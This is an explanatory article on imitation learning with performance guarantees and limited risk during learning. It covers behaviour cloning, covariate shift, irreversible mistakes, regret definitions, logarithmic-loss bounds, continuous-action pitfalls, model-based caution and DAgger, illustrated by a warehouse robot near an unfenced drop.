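# Imitation learning with performance guarantees and limited risk during learning

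## Imitation learning and the harm a learner can do while it learns

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, the learner, acquires a skill by copying an expert. The expert is usually a person and sometimes a program that performs well but runs too slowly for everyday use. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), lists "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as other names for imitation learning. Researchers have used it to drive cars, play Go and control robots (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, *Of Moments and Matching*, 2021).

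The main alternative to imitation learning is reinforcement learning, where a system tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts, often over thousands or millions of steps. An imitator starts from examples of an expert doing the task properly. It usually learns faster, and its designers don't have to invent a reward for every situation, but it is normally no better than the expert.

A learner that copies a competent expert is mostly safe once the copy is good, but it can do harm before then. If it acts in the world while still learning, it will do things the expert would never have done, and some of them can't be undone. The practical question is whether a method can both come with a proof that the learner performs about as well as the expert and keep the damage small during learning.

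Suppose a warehouse's only robot is a wheeled one that moves crates along a loading platform with an unfenced drop on one side. A fall would destroy it. The expert is an operator who has driven the robot by remote control for years without an accident.

### From demonstrations to a policy

At every moment the robot is in some state (its position, heading, speed and load) and takes some action, such as steering left or braking. A policy is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. The operator has a policy too. She probably couldn't write it down, but she can drive while a computer logs each state and the action she took in it. This recording is called a demonstration.

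The horizon, $T$, is the number of decisions over which performance counts. At one decision a second, a shift of a little under three hours gives $T = 10{,}000$. If $r(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, a policy $\pi$ has expected performance

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Swamy and colleagues define the imitation gap as $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$, the expert's performance minus the learner's. The learner has no access to $r$, so it has to close the gap using only what the expert does.

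The simplest method, behaviour cloning, treats imitation as an ordinary prediction problem, in which the learner uses the recordings to predict the expert's action in each state. It suffers from covariate shift, a mismatch between the states in the training data and those the learner's own actions lead to. The operator always keeps a metre from the edge, so no recording shows the right action for a robot with one wheel on the edge. A cloned policy that steers slightly wrong drifts outwards, reaches states unlike any in its data, and steers worse there. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of a misaligned grasp, which leaves a robot hand in a scene absent from its training data. Imperfect demonstrations add to the problem, according to *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025), because the learner also copies the expert's mistakes.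 The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists covariate shift among the primary obstacles to trusting deployed cloned policies. In the worst case, the resulting loss grows with the square of the horizon.

A learner can avoid some of this harm if it can query the expert, that is, ask the expert what to do at a given step or let the expert act. The DAgger algorithm, for instance, collects the expert's answers in states that the learner itself has reached.

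A restart returns the environment to its starting state after an episode, so mistakes have no lasting effect. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022) give the example of a driving system that gets a new car after every crash, which has restarts, unlike a system with a single car. All the earlier formal work on imitation that they reviewed assumed restarts. An accurate enough simulator would provide them artificially, but many environments are hard to simulate. Their example is a sales representative who emails clients, where no one can reset a damaged relationship and no simulator could predict what each client will want.

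### When a mistake is permanent

The toy problem CLIFF, which Swamy and colleagues describe as folklore, is a simple version of the loading platform. A single wrong action puts the learner in a state it can never leave. Suppose the learner takes that action at the first step with probability $\varepsilon$, and loses 1 for the action and 1 for each step that follows. It then loses $T$ with probability $\varepsilon$ and nothing otherwise, so the imitation gap is $\varepsilon T$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 10{,}000$, the gap is 10, which is small over 10,000 decisions, but it is an average that no single run loses. Out of a thousand robots, about 999 lose nothing and one goes over the edge at the first step and loses 10,000.

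Swamy and colleagues also define a recoverability constant, roughly the number of steps the expert would need to recover from an arbitrary mistake. The constant is small if the robot's worst possible mistake is turning down the wrong aisle, but it rises to about the length of the horizon if the robot can go over the drop.

Recordings alone aren't enough for a learner in such places. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) uses similar hard cases, in which the expert's action earns a reward of 1 in every ordinary state and any other action leads to a "bad state" with no exit and no reward. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) explains that, in a state missing from the data, the learner has no evidence about which action the expert would choose or what any action does. With two or more actions available, it guesses right at most half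 the time, and after a wrong guess it never earns reward again.

### Three things called risk

The literature uses "risk" for several quantities, and a method can do well on one of them and terribly on another.

The most direct is the loss suffered during training: dropped crates, scraped paint, possibly the robot. Its usual measure is regret, which is how much worse the learner does than the expert, counted while it is learning. Many authors compare the learner with the best possible policy instead. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, compare it with the expert, who may be less than perfect, and that is the natural standard for imitation. They start the expert and the learner from the same state, run each separately for $T$ steps, and subtract:

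$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r\big(s_t^{E}, \pi_E(s_t^{E})\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\Big].$$

Here $s_t^{E}$ is the state the expert would have reached by step $t$, and $s_t$ is where the learner actually is.

Cohen and colleagues compare the probability of a bad event, such as the robot going over the edge, when the learner is in place with its probability had the expert been in control the whole time. Any event that would have been very unlikely under the expert should stay unlikely under the learner. This comparison doesn't require anyone to quantify how bad the event is, which helps when that is hard to do. They argue that an expert who keeps the chance of something down to one in a billion may have an extremely good reason, which a bounded loss function does not capture.

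The finished policy can also carry tail risk. *RAIL* (2017) examined learners trained by generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which pairs the learner with a second network trained to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the expert's. The costs of these learners' runs had heavier tails than the expert's, meaning that very high-cost runs were more common. The paper measured this tail risk by conditional value at risk (CVaR), roughly the average cost over the worst few per cent of runs. *Risk-Sensitive Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) aimed for a learner whose CVaR is at least as good as the expert's.

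CVaR in this sense measures the risk of the trained policy. A robot could have an excellent CVaR even if nine earlier robots fell off the platform during training. The discussion from here on covers losses during training and the probability of a bad event. Tail risk after training is a related problem with its own methods.

### Three things called sample efficiency

A method that limits harm has to give up something else, such as sample efficiency, which can mean needing few demonstrations, few queries, or few steps in the environment. For the robot, the operator spends some hours driving to provide demonstrations, at a time she chooses. Queries interrupt her whenever the learner needs an answer. Steps in the environment require nothing from her directly, but the robot may fall during any step the learner takes by itself.

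In the experiments of *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), the paper that introduced GAIL, the method needed little expert data but about as many environment samples as the reinforcement-learning algorithm that had trained the experts from rewards. Collecting that many samples in a simulator only takes computing time, but on the platform it would be infeasible.

Even the unit of counting changes the verdict. Li and Zhang (2024), in *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, start from an earlier result that no interactive method can beat behaviour cloning in general if one counts whole annotated trajectories. They then count single annotated states, and prove that asking questions does win when the expert can recover cheaply from mistakes and a query isn't too expensive. In their accounting a recorded state-action pair costs 1 and a query costs $C \geq 1$, so for episodes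 of length $T$ the bill is

$$T \cdot N_{\text{demonstrations}} + C \cdot N_{\text{queries}}.$$

Twenty recorded trips of 1,000 decisions each, plus 2,000 queries at $C = 3$, come to 26,000 units.

That is a sensible measure of the operator's time, but it leaves out the risk to the robot. Each query in Li and Zhang's algorithm concerns a state drawn from a fresh run of the current, half-trained policy, so those 2,000 queries mean up to 2,000 trips along the edge. Ignoring the risk of these trips is reasonable if the robot can restart after a failure, but badly misleading if it can't.

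### Heaven or Hell

Even a careful robot can do harm if it learns on its own. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that reinforcement learning algorithms of its day learned about bad states only by visiting them. Plaut and colleagues reduce the difficulty to a problem they call "Heaven or Hell", in which a learner has two actions and has tried neither. One leads to high reward forever, the other to low reward forever, and nothing the learner can observe beforehand distinguishes them.

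Suppose two worlds are identical except that the action leading to Heaven in one leads to Hell in the other. The learner has the same data in both until it chooses, so its probability $p$ of choosing the first action is also the same. It ends up in Hell with probability $1-p$ in one world and $p$ in the other, and the larger of these is at least one half. If the reward per step is 1 in Heaven and 0 in Hell, an expert who knows the way collects $T-1$ more than a learner in Hell, so the expected regret is at least $(T-1)/2$ in at least one of the worlds. For a shift of 10,000 decisions, that is about 5,000, or half the available reward. A better exploration schedule can only change $p$, so the bound still holds. Always taking a third action that leads to neither doesn't help either, because the learner then never reaches Heaven.

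Every solution therefore needs an assumption from outside the original problem. Plaut and colleagues classify the solutions by these assumptions. Most work assumes that the learner can recover from any error, either because it gets restarted or because the environment is "communicating", meaning that some sequence of actions leads from any state to any other. Neither condition holds when a robot falls and cannot recover.

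A smaller body of work gives the learner prior knowledge of what is safe. In some papers, the learner has the exact safety constraint from the start, such as a correct map with the edge marked on it in the robot's case. Others provide one policy known to be safe and combine it with periodic restarts. Such knowledge is worth using when it exists, but the problem is harder when designers can't list the hazards.

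The remaining option is to let the learner ask an expert. The operator can tell the robot which action leads over the edge without either of them having to try it, so the learner gets information about Hell without entering it. Plaut and colleagues think this suits settings where people already work alongside the machine, such as a human surgeon who oversees an automated one or a backup driver in an autonomous car. They present this as replacing one assumption with another that they find more natural when the stakes are high, and don't claim to have escaped the Heaven or Hell problem. The approach still assumes that someone competent is available at the right moment, and the learner needs a rule for recognising that moment.

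### Why a small average is not enough

The standard target in learning theory is sublinear regret, which means that total regret grows more slowly than the horizon $T$, so the average per step goes to zero. For example, a bound of $\sqrt{T}$ allows a total regret of 100 over 10,000 steps, or 0.01 per step, and over a million steps the allowed average falls to 0.001. Such a bound is easy to mistake for a safety guarantee.

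Whether it is one depends on the definition of regret. A common definition compares learner and expert on the learner's own sequence of states. Once the robot is at the bottom of the drop, the expert's actions there would be as useless as its own, so regret stops accumulating and the fall adds at most one step's reward. The formula above, from Plaut and colleagues, compares separate runs instead. It counts all the reward the expert would have gone on to collect, so a fall at the first step gives a regret of $T-1$. This definition is better, but low regret still doesn't rule out a fall. A regret of 100 over 10,000 steps is compatible with a robot that is certain to fall a hundred steps before the end of the shift, or with one that has a 1 per cent chance of falling at the start.

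The chance of a fall also accumulates over a shift. If it is $1/T$ at each of $T$ steps, the chance of finishing the shift without a fall is $(1 - 1/T)^T$. This is about 37 per cent whether $T$ is ten thousand or ten million, even though the risk at each step shrinks towards zero as $T$ grows. To reduce the chance of a fall over 10,000 steps to roughly one in ten thousand, the chance at each step has to be about one in a hundred million.

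In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define regret in terms of the probability of avoiding catastrophe. Let $\mu_t$ be the probability of avoiding catastrophe at step $t$, given that none has happened yet. The product $\mu_1 \mu_2 \cdots \mu_T$ is then the probability of avoiding catastrophe over the whole horizon, and regret is the expert's product minus the learner's. They require regret to go to zero as $T$ grows, a condition they call subconstant regret. The strength of this guarantee depends on the expert. An operator who almost never has an accident sets a demanding standard, but any learner can meet the standard set by one who will eventually drive off the platform. They suggest that it may be better to avoid applications with no reliably safe expert altogether.

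## Learning from recorded demonstrations without acting

Behaviour cloning adds no risk during learning, because the learner doesn't act. In this phase, the warehouse robot can go over the edge only if the operator drives it over. All of the learner's risk comes at deployment, when it first controls the robot. The method's safety therefore depends on what we can prove, or at least check, about the policy before it runs.

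### Why errors grow with the square of the horizon

Let $\varepsilon$ be the probability that the cloned policy picks a different action from the expert's, averaged over the steps of the expert's runs. Designers can estimate it by holding back some recordings from training and measuring how often the policy disagrees with the expert on them. Assume the expert always takes the same action in the same state, and each step earns a reward between 0 and 1.

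Now start the learner and the expert from the same state. Until their first disagreement they take the same actions, so the learner meets the same states as the expert, and $\varepsilon$ describes its error rate there. Over $T$ steps these chances add up to $T\varepsilon$, so the probability of any disagreement during the run is at most $T\varepsilon$. After a disagreement the learner may be in a state that no recording covers. The proof assumes the worst, which is that it earns nothing from then on, at a cost of at most $T$. Multiplying the probability by the cost gives

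$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le T\varepsilon \cdot T = T^2\varepsilon.$$

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, which credits the rigorous version to a 2010 paper by Ross and Bagnell, also gives an informal sum that shows where the square comes from. If the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step, its first error comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs the $T-t+1$ steps that remain. The expected loss is then

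$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \;\le\; \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2}.$$

For $T = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, the bound $T^2\varepsilon$ is 1, or about one expected mistake per run if every step spent off course counts as a mistake. The sum itself is about 0.5, so the simpler bound is loose by a factor of two. A learner that returned to the course immediately after each error would make only $T\varepsilon = 0.01$ expected mistakes per run. As with the cliff, about 99 runs in 100 go perfectly, and the other one spends around fifty steps off course.

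The same $\varepsilon$ is too large for a full shift. With $T = 10{,}000$, the bound is 10,000, which is all of the available reward, and the sum is about 3,700. Reducing the bound to 1 requires an error rate of one in a hundred million. To confirm this with 95 per cent confidence, the designers would need roughly 300 million held-out decisions with no disagreements, which is more than nine years of driving at one decision a second.

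When mistakes are recoverable, an expert who corrects the learner while it acts can reduce the bound to order $T\varepsilon$, but the learner then has to act before it is competent.

### How many recordings it takes

For an environment with $|S|$ states, a deterministic expert and $N$ recorded trajectories of $T$ steps each, *Toward the Fundamental Limits* proves that behaviour cloning has an expected error rate of order $|S|/N$, and so an imitation gap of order $|S|T^2/N$. With 100 states and 100 steps, the gap is a million divided by $N$, up to a constant. If the expert acts partly at random, the bound grows by a factor of $\log N$, but it still doesn't depend on the number of available actions.

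The paper also proves that no algorithm can do better in the worst case, even one that skips the recordings, acts for $N$ episodes and queries the expert as it goes. In the hardest environments, then, a robot that goes out onto the platform to ask questions needs as many episodes as one that stays parked and studies recordings, so the risk of going out has no benefit if only the number of episodes matters.

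Ross and Bagnell's original example showed that a policy with error rate $\varepsilon$ can lose on the order of $T^2\varepsilon$, but not that a sensible learner would end up with such a policy. In that example, behaviour cloning matches the expert perfectly after one recorded trajectory.

Knowing how the environment responds to actions does help. An algorithm called Mimic-MD copies the expert in every recorded state, and elsewhere chooses actions so that the states it would reach are distributed like the expert's. For a deterministic expert, its gap is of order

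$$\min\left\{\, T\sqrt{|S|/N},\;\; |S|\,T^{3/2}/N \,\right\},$$

and no algorithm with this knowledge can get below order $|S|T/N$ in general. In the example with 100 states and 100 steps, the number of trajectories needed for a gap of about 1 falls from around a million to around a hundred thousand. The robot's designers would need an exact model of how it moves on the platform, which is a lot to ask, though no one has to drive near the edge to use it.

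### Training with logarithmic loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that much of the dependence on the horizon in these limits comes from particular assumptions and a particular way of measuring error. The classical analysis counts how often the learner disagrees with the expert. They instead analysed the logarithmic loss, which practitioners already used widely and which is also used to train language models. For each recorded action, the loss is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the learner's policy gave to that action. The loss is about 0.1 if the policy gave the expert's action a probability of 0.9, and about 6.9 if it gave a probability of 0.001.

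Let $\Pi$ be the set of candidate policies, $|\Pi|$ their number, and $R$ the most reward that a whole run can earn. With probability at least $1-\delta$, a learner trained on $N$ trajectories satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon $T$ does not appear in the bound because the proof compares whole runs. With a deterministic expert, the learner's run and the expert's are identical up to the first disagreement, so the probability that they ever disagree is the same whether it is measured on the states the learner visits or on those the expert visits. The recordings supply the expert's states. Minimising the logarithmic loss fits the probability of entire trajectories, which directly controls the probability of disagreement. The classical analysis bounds the error at a single step and then multiplies by $T$ to cover the run, which makes the bound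 looser than necessary.

The bound requires that the expert be deterministic and that its policy be among the candidates (realizability). In addition, $\log|\Pi|$ must not grow with the horizon, which is reasonable if the policy uses the same parameters at every step, as nearly all practical systems do. If the policy has a separate rule for each step, $\log|\Pi|$ grows in proportion to $T$. With up to 1 unit of reward per step, $R$ also equals $T$, so the bound is again quadratic in $T$. This is why the result doesn't contradict the lower bound in *Toward the Fundamental Limits*, whose hard cases allow separate rules. With shared parameters and reward at every step, the gap grows linearly in $T$.

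Setting the reward to 1 for finishing the shift on the platform and 0 otherwise gives a safety bound. Then $R = 1$, and the imitation gap is how much more likely the learner is to fall than the operator. With a million candidate policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is about $140/N$, whatever the horizon, here the length of the shift. A thousand recorded shifts would keep the extra risk below 14 per cent, but reducing it to one in ten thousand would take 1.4 million. For rare and catastrophic events, the bound therefore still requires more demonstrations than one operator and one robot could record.

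Foster and colleagues also proved a lower bound of order $T/N$ that holds even for learners who can query the expert, and even when every mistake can be corrected with little loss. Their proof uses an example with only two states, two actions and two candidate policies. So if expert data is counted in whole trajectories, rather than in single states as Li and Zhang do, querying the expert can't in general improve on learning from recordings without further assumptions about the policies.

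Experts who vary their actions are harder to copy. If an operator sometimes passes a pillar on the left and sometimes on the right, the policy is stochastic and the gap shrinks with $1/\sqrt{N}$, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. With reward at every step, the number of trajectories needed can grow with $T^2$ again. It grows linearly with $T$ if no single action changes the expert's expected future reward by much, but this condition fails near a platform edge, where one action can cause a fall.

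Foster and colleagues' experiments fit the theory, though the tasks were fairly easy. They trained experts by reinforcement learning on a simulated walking robot, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on the Atari game BeamRider, with horizons from 50 to 300. With total reward scaled to the same range, the cloned policy's shortfall from the expert did not depend on the horizon for the walker, and got slightly smaller at longer horizons in BeamRider. The researchers still expect the instabilities that practitioners report to be real, and think current theoretical assumptions are too coarse to explain them.

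### When actions are continuous

One such assumption is that a learner can match the expert's action exactly. This is possible when the choices are "left", "right" and "brake", but not when the action is a steering angle. If the expert turns the wheel 12.30 degrees and the learner turns it 12.31, that counts as a disagreement, and the same will happen at practically every step. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case in which $N$ examples are enough to learn a function to within about $1/N$, yet the expected rate of exact disagreement stays at 1. Both the $T^2\varepsilon$ bound and the logarithmic-loss bound then hold only trivially.

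It would be natural to hope that small numerical errors stay small, particularly in a system that settles down by itself after a disturbance. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that this hope can fail badly. In their examples the expert is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially fast, both when the expert is in control and when no one is. Let $\varepsilon_N$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own states. For any learner that returns a "simple" policy, some environment in the family makes its error at deployment at least a constant times

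$$\min\left\{\, 1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_N,\;\; \frac{1}{ML^2} \right\},$$

where $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how sharply curved the policy may be. A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds either no randomness or the same randomness everywhere. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and about 17,000 at 200.

The construction relies on two environments that look the same in the demonstrations and need opposite corrections. The state has a forward direction, which the recordings cover, and a sideways direction, in which they never show how to respond to a displacement. Suppose the learner reacts to a sideways displacement $x$ with a correction $ax$, where it has to choose $a$. Once it copies the expert in the forward direction, the displacement at each step gets multiplied by

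$$1 + \mu + a \;\text{ in one environment, and }\; a - \left(1 - \tfrac{\mu}{4}\right) \;\text{ in the other,}$$

where $\mu$ is a small positive number that sets how hard the example is. With $\mu = 0.5$, the multipliers are $a + 1.5$ and $a - 0.875$. The displacement shrinks only if the multiplier lies between $-1$ and $1$. The two multipliers always differ by 2.375, so no choice of $a$ works in both environments. The best compromise gives a factor of about 1.19 in each, which turns one millimetre into more than five metres in 50 steps.

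Doing nothing would be safe, since both environments settle by themselves. But the first settles only because of a coupling between the two directions, which the expert's forward action cancels. The expert remains stable because it has the right sideways correction. A learner that copies only the visible half of the behaviour, the forward action, removes the natural stability without supplying that correction. Some runs start in a separate region where the expert follows a complicated function that no finite set of recordings can determine. The learner's small error there gives it the initial sideways push.

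In simulations of this system, error on held-out demonstrations fell throughout training, but the policy performed increasingly badly when run. Random actions did better than every learned policy. A designer who used held-out error, the usual test, to decide when the robot was ready would have been misled.

Simchowitz and colleagues identify several ways around this result. A learner that knows the dynamics can restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable. Policies outside the simple class can also succeed on this construction. These include action chunking, where the learner commits to several actions and lets the system settle in between, and diffusion policies, which generate actions by a process whose randomness varies with the state. Both are common in robotics, and both did better than plain cloning in the simulations. Plain cloning is enough if the recorded states are sufficiently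 spread out, as they might be if noise perturbs the expert's actions. The error then grows only about linearly with the horizon. On the loading platform, though, collecting such data means the operator must sometimes drive closer to the edge, so part of the risk is taken during the demonstrations.

When the environment itself is unstable, as when a robot balances on two wheels, no choice of policy class helps. For this case, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as $2^T\varepsilon_N$ until it reaches a constant. The bound applies to every algorithm that learns from recordings alone, provided the state has enough dimensions.

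### Checking a policy before it runs

A worst-case theorem covers every environment in a class, but designers care about one policy in one environment. Brown and Niekum (2017) address that case in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They bound how much worse a given policy is than the best possible one when no reward has been specified. The policy can come from any source, including behaviour cloning.

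Their method starts from inverse reinforcement learning, which works backwards from behaviour to the rewards that would explain it. Many rewards could explain the same driving, so the method samples a large collection, in proportion to how plausible each is given the demonstrations. For each sampled reward $R_i$ it computes the loss

$$Z_i = V^{*}_{R_i} - V^{\pi}_{R_i},$$

the value of the best policy for that reward minus the value of the policy under test. It then sorts the losses and reads off a high one. To bound the 95th percentile with 95 per cent confidence from 1,000 samples, the formula picks the 961st smallest loss. The extra eleven places above the 950th allow for sampling error. The calculation treats the samples as independent, which successive draws from this kind of sampler generally aren't, so the stated confidence is somewhat optimistic.

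Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random navigation tasks on a nine-by-nine grid. The average bound on the 95th percentile was 0.94 with one demonstration, 0.25 with five and 0.13 with nine. Across these tests, the bound was at least as large as the true loss about 98 per cent of the time. An older guarantee by Syed and Schapire gave bounds of 143 with one demonstration and 48 with nine. These bounds are uninformative because losses in these tasks can't exceed 20. The older guarantee would need 23,146 demonstrations to match the new bound with one.

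An experiment in a driving simulator ranked three policies using one demonstration of 100 steps. A policy that avoided collisions got a bound of 0.85, one that ignored other cars got 1.09, and one that deliberately hit them got 2.44, so the ranking was correct. A cruder method, which compares how often each policy and the expert visit various situations, ranked the safe policy last because that policy tended to use a different lane from the expert's.

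The warehouse designers could therefore fit a policy to some of the operator's recorded trips, compute the bound, and ask her to record more if it is too high. Brown and Niekum propose such a loop for a hospital robot that has learned to lift patients out of bed. The robot would keep requesting demonstrations until its loss was, with high confidence, within an acceptable margin. In their experiments, the bound tightened as demonstrations accumulated, but they didn't run the loop itself. Repeated checking would also need care, because each check is another chance for the bound to come out too low.

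The assumptions are demanding. The reward must be a weighted sum of features the designers have already listed, so a robot whose features omit the edge would fall off despite a reassuring bound. The expert must choose better actions with higher probability, according to a formula in which $c$ sets how reliable the expert is assumed to be. When the demonstrator acted at random a fifth of the time and $c$ was 50, the method gave the demonstrations too much weight and often underestimated the loss. Values of $c$ above 1 and up to 10 worked well. The method also requires calculating the policy's performance without running it, which takes a model of the environment or a simulator.

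The percentile here ranges over possible rewards, and for each reward the loss is still an average over runs. A rare fall can disappear into that average. *RAIL* had dealt with the other tail, the worst runs, earlier in 2017. It added a penalty to GAIL's training objective:

$$\lambda\left(\nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\text{cost of a run} - \nu,\, 0)\big]\right).$$

The part in brackets, minimised over the threshold $\nu$, equals the CVaR, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. With $\alpha = 0.9$, the penalty falls on the tenth of runs with the highest cost. The paper reports lower tail risk than GAIL's in simulated control tasks. However, the learner collects fresh runs at each of 200 to 1,500 training iterations, so the method, like GAIL, is suited to training in a simulator.

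### What staying near the demonstrations costs

Model-based imitation is a compromise between learning only from recordings and practising extensively in the real environment. The learner uses demonstrations and a limited number of real steps to build a model of the environment, then practises inside the model. The policy may exploit the model's errors, so CMIL (2024) penalises actions whose predicted results are uncertain. CMIL also collects its real data with this cautious policy, so it stays near the demonstrations and learns little about how to return to them after a mistake.

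*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) measured the drawbacks of this caution. Its method, RECON, keeps CMIL's cautious policy and adds an explorer that gathers data during training but is not deployed. The explorer receives a bonus for reaching states where the model is uncertain, scaled by an estimate of whether the cautious policy could recover from there. RECON makes this estimate by running the cautious policy for five steps inside the model and scoring how far its behaviour returns to normal. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 150 steps in short bursts and the cautious policy acts for the other 350.

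Both methods had the same demonstrations, the same number of real steps on each task and the same objective for the final policy, so the main difference was where the data came from. The table gives average results over three training runs, with CMIL first and RECON second. Hopper and Walker are simulated legged robots, scored by total reward. The other tasks involve robot arms and mazes and are scored by success rate. The last three columns show how the finished policy performed under disturbances absent from training.

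| Task | Undisturbed | Noisy actions | Delayed actions | Pushes or changed physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 905.8 / 909.1 | 862.9 / 882.2 | 408.5 / 596.2 | 864.0 / 916.0 |
| Walker | 421.2 / 593.9 | 401.6 / 572.8 | 133.0 / 184.9 | 378.6 / 514.6 |
| Drawer | 100 / 100 | 100 / 96.7 | 95.0 / 96.7 | 100 / 92.6 |
| Faucet | 30.0 / 70.0 | 15.0 / 75.0 | 5.0 / 85.0 | 15.6 / 66.1 |
| Handle | 75.0 / 70.0 | 67.5 / 77.5 | 80.0 / 80.0 | 77.8 / 86.1 |
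| Hammer | 0.0 / 2.5 | 8.3 / 6.3 | 8.3 / 26.3 | 10.0 / 3.9 |
| U-Maze | 40.0 / 45.0 | 31.7 / 38.3 | 36.7 / 44.2 | 32.5 / 38.3 |
| PointMaze | 41.3 / 100 | 42.0 / 99.0 | 30.3 / 100 | 16.0 / 47.0 |

RECON did better in 25 of the 32 comparisons, and CMIL in five. The differences on Walker, Faucet and PointMaze are large. Smaller differences deserve little weight, since RECON's faucet policy apparently succeeded more often with delayed actions than without, which suggests the figures are very noisy. RECON did better in PointMaze because momentum carried CMIL's policy wide at a turn and into the wall, and CMIL had collected little data on recovering from there. An explorer that sought uncertainty without using the recoverability estimate did worse than RECON later in training, most clearly on Walker and PointMaze.

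Chen and colleagues also explain the loss mathematically. The model's accuracy in the states a learner normally visits limits its error in recovery states only if normal visits also cover the recovery states. Otherwise, the model can be perfect on all its training data and still be arbitrarily wrong about what happens after a mistake.

For the warehouse robot this is a real drawback of caution, but RECON isn't a safe way to avoid it. The experiments evaluate the finished policy and don't count accidents during training. The recoverability estimate comes from the same learned model whose gaps exploration is meant to fill, so it could be wrong about the edge when the robot is exploring near it. Before either policy takes over, both RECON and CMIL also collect 5,000 steps of random actions in the real environment. At one decision a second, the robot would drive at random beside the drop for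 about 83 minutes.

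## DAgger and the rules that hand control back to the expert

A cloned policy's training data doesn't show how to recover from the policy's mistakes, because the expert doesn't make them. DAgger (Dataset Aggregation) collects the missing data by letting the learner make mistakes while the expert supplies the action she would have taken. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) introduced the algorithm in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and proved that its errors can grow in proportion to the horizon instead of the horizon's square. Because DAgger requires a half-trained learner to act, later variants try to reduce the danger with a gate, a rule that determines at each step whether the learner or the expert is in control.

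### The algorithm

For the warehouse robot, DAgger works like this:

1. The operator drives, and the learner fits a first policy to the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner's current policy drives. For every state the robot reaches, the operator records the action she would have taken, but the robot carries out its own.
3. The computer adds these labelled states to all the earlier data and fits a new policy to the whole collection.
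4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for $N$ iterations. The designers then keep whichever policy does best on validation data.

Suppose the first policy lets the robot drift to within 40 centimetres of the drop, closer than the operator ever goes. She labels that state "steer hard left", so the next policy has an example of what to do there.

### From the square of the horizon to the horizon

Ross and colleagues' proof treats training as a problem in online learning, where a learner commits to a choice in each round, finds out how good it was, and then chooses again. In round $i$ the learner picks a policy $\pi_i$. Its loss $\ell_i(\pi_i)$ is the rate at which it disagrees with the expert on the states it visited. The same states can score any other candidate $\pi$, which gives $\ell_i(\pi)$. An algorithm is "no-regret" if

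$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi_i) \;\le\; \min_{\pi}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i(\pi) + \gamma_N, \qquad \gamma_N \to 0.$$

Regret in this sense compares the learner with the best single candidate on the same data, not with the expert's reward.

Refitting to all the data so far is a standard online algorithm called Follow-the-Leader. It is no-regret if the loss is strongly convex, meaning roughly that it curves upwards everywhere around a single minimum. In practice, designers replace the disagreement rate with a smoother loss that is at least as large. With neural networks, the loss generally isn't strongly convex in the weights, so the theorem can serve as a guide, but its guarantee may not hold.

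The minimum on the right-hand side, $\varepsilon_N$, is small if some candidate matches the expert across the whole collection of states. The best round is at least as good as the average round, so at least one of the $N$ policies has a loss of at most $\varepsilon_N + \gamma_N$. This loss is measured on the states that the policy itself visits, whereas behaviour cloning only controls the loss on the states that the expert visits.

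It remains to turn an error rate into lost reward. Let $\varepsilon$ be the learner's rate of disagreement on its own states, and imagine a run in which the learner acts for the first $t$ steps and the expert finishes. Giving the learner one more step makes no difference unless the two disagree at that step. If they do, it costs at most $u$, the most reward that one wrong action can lose when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from a run with only the expert to a run with only the learner takes $T$ such extensions, so

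$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le uT\varepsilon.$$

The number $u$ is essentially the recoverability constant that Swamy and colleagues use. If the robot's worst mistake is a wrong turn that sets it back three steps, then with $T = 10{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.0001$ the gap is at most 3. If the worst mistake is driving over the edge, $u$ is about 10,000 and the bound is 10,000, which is all of the available reward. Behaviour cloning has the same $T^2\varepsilon$ bound, so DAgger has no advantage in the theorem when mistakes are permanent.

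### What the guarantee costs

The theorem requires on the order of $uT$ iterations, ignoring logarithmic factors, even in an idealised version with unlimited runs per iteration. If the omitted constant is 1, then $u = 3$ and $T = 10{,}000$ give 30,000 shifts, or more than nine years of continuous driving with the operator labelling every decision.

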